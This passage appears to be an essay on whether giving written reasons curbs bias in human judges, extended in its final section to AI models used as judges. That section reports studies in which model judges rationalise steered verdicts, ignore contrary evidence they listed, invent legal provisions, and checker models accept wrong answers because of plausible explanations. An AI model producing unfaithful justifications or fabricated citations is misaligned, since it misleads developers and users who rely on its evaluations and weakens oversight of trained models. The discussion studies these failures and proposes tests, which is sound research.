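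Psychologists have a version of the screening argument. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda reviewed evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. How much this requirement restrains people depends on how easily they find something reasonable when they want it to be true. *Moral Character Judgments and Motivated Cognition in Legal Reasoning* (Strohmaier and de Jong, 2023) describes several experiments in which the requirement restrained people very little.

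In one of these, Avani Sood and John Darley (2012) asked people about a man who went to a supermarket naked. Earlier tests had shown that people thought this harmed nobody but still wanted to make it a crime. The researchers told half the participants that the state may criminalise behaviour only if it causes harm. These participants were just as willing to punish the man as the others were, although they should have been less willing if the requirement constrained their verdicts. The requirement changed their stated reasons instead, leading them to report more harm than the others did.

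Sood (2015) found something similar with a real legal rule. American courts generally exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, but they make an exception if the police would inevitably have found it by lawful means. Participants read about an illegal car search that turned up drugs. Some read that the defendant had been selling heroin to high school students, and others that he had been selling marijuana to terminally ill cancer patients. The heroin group was more inclined to admit the evidence and justified this by saying that the police would have found it anyway, although the type of drug and its buyers have no obvious bearing on that question.

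The participants in these experiments were not judges, but the most direct evidence for the objection comes from Liu and Li's experiments with serving Chinese judges. Liu and Li first replicated earlier findings that factors outside the law can influence judges' decisions. Since judges rarely reveal such influences in their opinions, they then examined how judges justify the decisions these factors have influenced.

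They found that judges may use a range of legal techniques. Judges interpreted legal standards and concepts strategically and finessed whether a law applied. They also inferred or denied that one thing had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the facts.

An invented case shows how much freedom these techniques leave a judge. A cyclist rides into rubble that a builder left in an unlit lane and breaks his arm. The judge dislikes him because he was on his way home from cheating at cards. She could hold that reasonable care did not require a lamp, or that the safety rules for building sites don't extend to the lane. She could find that his speed caused the fall, or that no builder would expect a cyclist there at midnight. Or she could conclude from the testimony that there was enough moonlight to see by. These are all ordinary legal arguments,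 and a judge with no feelings about the cyclist might make any of them. If an earlier decision ruled one out, the judge who dislikes him would still have the others.

Liu and Li conclude that their results cast doubt on "reasoned elaboration", the practice of explaining a decision in detail, as a guarantee that judges are transparent and trustworthy. That seems right, because the results show that a judge can give adequate reasons for a biased verdict without revealing the bias in the opinion.

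These experiments are weaker evidence about how often the test works. A judge who felt drawn towards one side but gave up after failing to find an argument for it would look like a judge who had never been drawn to it. The experiments also need cases with room for disagreement, where screening should have the least effect, because researchers would find no bias in a case that every judge decided the same way.

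The findings do undermine the assumption that drafting exposes biased errors as often as innocent ones. Return to the bias that lowered *p* from 70% to 60%, and suppose that drafting overturns only 10% of the ten errors it causes, because a judge who badly wants a result will work harder to defend it. She then finishes with

60 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 70

right verdicts. Without the bias she would have had 78.5, so drafting has reduced the damage only from 10 points to 8.5. The requirement to give reasons still helps her overall, but mostly by catching innocent mistakes.

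Engel describes a process that may explain why. When the evidence is ambiguous, people reason from the evidence to a conclusion, and also from a provisional conclusion back to the evidence, until the two are consistent. By the time the judge starts to write, the moonlight may seem brighter to her than it did when she first read the testimony. She can then pass the test sincerely, because she is testing the verdict against her changed view of the evidence.

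### Limits on what a judge can justify

One reply is that the objection exaggerates how often the law leaves the outcome open. Schauer's book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* points out that when the words of a statute give a sensible answer, that answer usually settles the case. People seldom dispute such cases, and when they do, they seldom go to court or appeal. For example, a driver who takes an ordinary pickup truck into a park with a "no vehicles" rule is unlikely to find a lawyer who will appeal, however sympathetic the driver's situation. Anyone who judges the law by published appeals therefore misses most of the easy cases.

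This reply works well for law in general but less well for appellate judges, because they hear the cases in which reasons constrain least. Some of those cases are hard because the words are vague, and others because the words are clear but the result seems wrong. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* gives the example of a statute, probably badly drafted, that required people to file papers "prior to December 31". A judge can easily write an opinion enforcing that deadline against someone who filed on the 31st, but to excuse him she has to find an argument against the plain words. Screening can still change the verdict here, but it favours the literal reading whether or not that is the better result.

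Another reply is that people stretch the law only within limits. Strohmaier and de Jong cite work suggesting that people bend their beliefs only as much as they need to reach the conclusion they want, and usually stay within what they can reasonably justify to themselves and others. Even Sood's participants relied on a real exception to the rule, for evidence that the police would have found anyway. Without that exception, some of them might have excluded the heroin.

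But strong motives can overcome these limits. Strohmaier and de Jong describe a more recent experiment in which Nina Strohminger and David Melnikoff assigned people to act as defence or prosecution lawyers in a case where the defendant was unmistakably guilty. Acting for the defence led people to question his guilt, even though this meant giving some weight to explanations such as the theory that aliens had cloned him and the clone had committed the crime. Judges don't have clients, so this finding may apply more to lawyers who draft opinions for judges than to the judges themselves.

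Professional training may help too. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, studied 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Both groups were divided along cultural lines on issues such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. According to Engel's survey, the judges' personal attitudes did not affect their decisions, but laypeople's did. If judges could and did justify any verdict they wanted, their attitudes should have affected their decisions. But the result doesn't show that written reasons constrained them, since training may have changed their first impressions. It also concerns only political attitudes, and in other experiments a defendant's personal characteristics swayed judges a great deal.

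The kind of rule probably also matters. Engel cites research by Erik Girvan (2016) in which legal education reduced the effect of stereotypes only when people had learned simple rules, not standards that called for judgment. A rule that notice must arrive within thirty days leaves less to argue about than a rule that it must arrive within a reasonable time. Lawmakers can therefore strengthen screening by writing tighter rules, although these produce more results like the one in the filing case.

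When the reasons are written and who writes them may also matter. Engel compares Liu and Li's findings with Liu's earlier result that writing reasons before deciding reduced bias. The findings are compatible if judges who already have a verdict use their skill to defend it, while judges who write first are more open to changing their minds. Liu also found that delegating the writing, as judges do with law clerks, reinforced biases.

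Researchers could test screening directly by giving judges several versions of a case that all include the same irrelevant but moving fact, with the law looser in some versions than in others. Only half the judges would have to write reasons. If screening works, writing should reduce the effect of the fact more when the law is tight. If it reduced the effect equally in every version, slowing down or thinking harder would be a better explanation. No one seems to have published this experiment.

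### Sound reasons that mislead

Suppose screening works well and the judge's verdict for the tenant is correct. One can still object that she misled people by giving a reason that did not lead her to the verdict. This objection is about candour, so showing that screening produces more correct verdicts does not answer it.

Leibowitz (1997), in *American Constitutional Communication*, argues that American appellate judges' authority comes from a close connection between the office and the mind of the person who holds it, so they should decide sincerely and not strategically. He draws on the law professor David Shapiro, who held that a problem of candour arises only when a judge writes or supports a statement he does not believe. Shapiro identified several motives for doing this, including wanting to make the law look continuous, needing to hold a majority together, and fearing what people would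 do if they knew the truth. Leibowitz thinks the most common motive is loyalty to colleagues and to the institution.

By Shapiro's definition, the judge who pitied the tenant may have done nothing wrong. She believes that she has described the statute correctly and that it supports her ruling. If she is unaware of her pity, she also believes that she ruled as she did because of the statute. Under this definition, a judge does wrong if she lies about the law or signs an opinion she rejects, but not if she sincerely rationalises. Yet both kinds of judge may mislead readers in the same way.

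The harm this does depends on what the judge does next. A lawyer who reads the opinion will tell landlords that they can give notice by email. If the judge follows her stated reason in the next case, the advice is good and her private motive makes no practical difference. If she avoids applying it whenever she pities the tenant, landlords who relied on the opinion will lose cases they expected to win. Commitment therefore answers part of the objection from candour, because a reason that didn't cause the first verdict can still be an honest guide to later ones if the judge treats it as binding.

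Requiring sound reasons cannot prevent every bias, because some biases affect only cases in which the law allows either verdict. Imagine 100 disputes in which a competent judge could write a sound opinion for either party, and a judge who rules for the more likeable one in 80 of them. Each opinion is sound, and no single verdict is legally wrong. The injustice is in the pattern, which a reader could find only by comparing many cases and knowing which party was more likeable in each. If the judge admitted to sympathy in the opinions, people could object to it. Sound reasons make the bias harder to find than no reasons would, because readers are more likely to suspect an unexplained ruling.

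Legal rules sometimes prevent judges from being fully candid. China bans citing earlier cases as the basis for a judgment, so an opinion that obeys the ban can't admit that one of them persuaded the judge. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports that judges in its experiment took precedent into account, although most Chinese judges in past surveys said it played at most a marginal role. Hiding the influence of precedent is less troubling than hiding pity, because precedent is a respectable influence on a court, but the losing party still gets no chance to argue that the earlier case was different.

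Some evidence suggests that candour need not make rulings less acceptable, though judges may worry that it would. Engel describes research by Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich (2011) in which people who disagreed with a ruling accepted it more readily if the court acknowledged that the other side had a point. Admitting that a case was close is a modest form of candour, and a judge can do it without knowing what led her to her verdict.

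### What would have to be true of a model judge

Screening can work on a model only if the model finds some verdicts hard to justify. There is little sign that models do when the answer can't be checked step by step. Models produce reasons for choices that researchers implanted by steering, and Tapwal and colleagues found that model judges frequently rationalised when the labels on two summaries changed. Structured chain-of-thought prompts and another change to the procedure reduced the problem. But the study covered only summaries, depended on particular methods of scoring the explanations, and did not report confidence intervals, so it is weak evidence of how much such prompts help elsewhere.

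A model may also fail to act on a difficulty that it has written down itself. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), model judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. For some claims, the correct verdict was that the evidence conflicted, and the judges could give that verdict. When they sided with one view instead, their own lists usually contained evidence against it. This happened less often with two open-weight models, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

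This resembles a judge's opinion that "won't write", except that the model finishes it anyway. The contrary evidence was whatever the model had listed as contrary, and some of it may have been trivial. Still, the result suggests that developers who give a model a way to decline would also have to check that the model uses it.

A model can easily justify any verdict if it invents the law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested AI on material from the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts, reports that models tend to cite irrelevant or non-existent provisions. The researchers required each justification to use only provisions and facts that had already been extracted, which reduced the risk of invented reasoning. This constrains the model somewhat as a statute constrains a human judge when it doesn't support the verdict she has in mind. The model could still misread a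 genuine provision, so someone has to check the argument as well as the citation.

When a model judge's scores go straight into training another model, its reasons may often go unread. Developers could use a second model to check them, but plausible reasons can mislead the checker. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 model judges that can process images as well as text, and compared their verdicts on wrong answers with and without an explanation. An ordinary explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average. An explanation written to persuade had about the same effect, lowering the rate by 12.5 points.

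Explanations changed some of the judges' most confident verdicts. Of the answers a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation, it accepted 36% to 39% when it saw a plausible explanation, but only 10% when it saw an empty one that gave the answer no support. So the content of the explanation seems to have reversed more than a quarter of these rejections.

Seeing an explanation lowered the open-source models' rejection rates for wrong answers by about 20 points, and those of four of the six proprietary models by 4 to 13. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers, as a good checker should if the explanation contains a flaw. For the rest, it may be safer to have the checker assess the answer before it reads the reasons. These models were checking answers, not another judge's verdicts, but a checker that accepts a wrong answer because of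 a plausible explanation might well accept a wrong verdict for the same reason.

Having to give reasons afterward could affect a model's verdict, and this effect is easier to measure in a model than in a person. One version of GPT-4 rated dialogues more harshly when Chen and colleagues asked it to give reasons after its score than when they asked for a score alone. The need to give reasons may have steered it away from scores it couldn't justify, or the word "issues" in the request may have made it harsher.

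A model usually judges each item in a separate run, without access to the reasons it gave for the last one, so those reasons cannot commit it to anything. The fixed criteria that Feng and colleagues tested come closest to such a commitment, but the model wrote them before reaching any verdict, whereas Schauer's argument concerns a reason given for one decision that then governs another.

Developers could build a similar system of precedent for a language model by storing each ruling with its reasons and showing the relevant ones to the model in later cases. They could then test whether the model still follows a reason when it leads to a verdict the model would not otherwise give. There seems to be no published evidence on this. A model might follow its stored reasons more faithfully than a judge follows hers, in which case one bad reason could decide thousands of cases. Or it might learn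 to argue that those reasons don't apply, as easily as it justifies its other conclusions.
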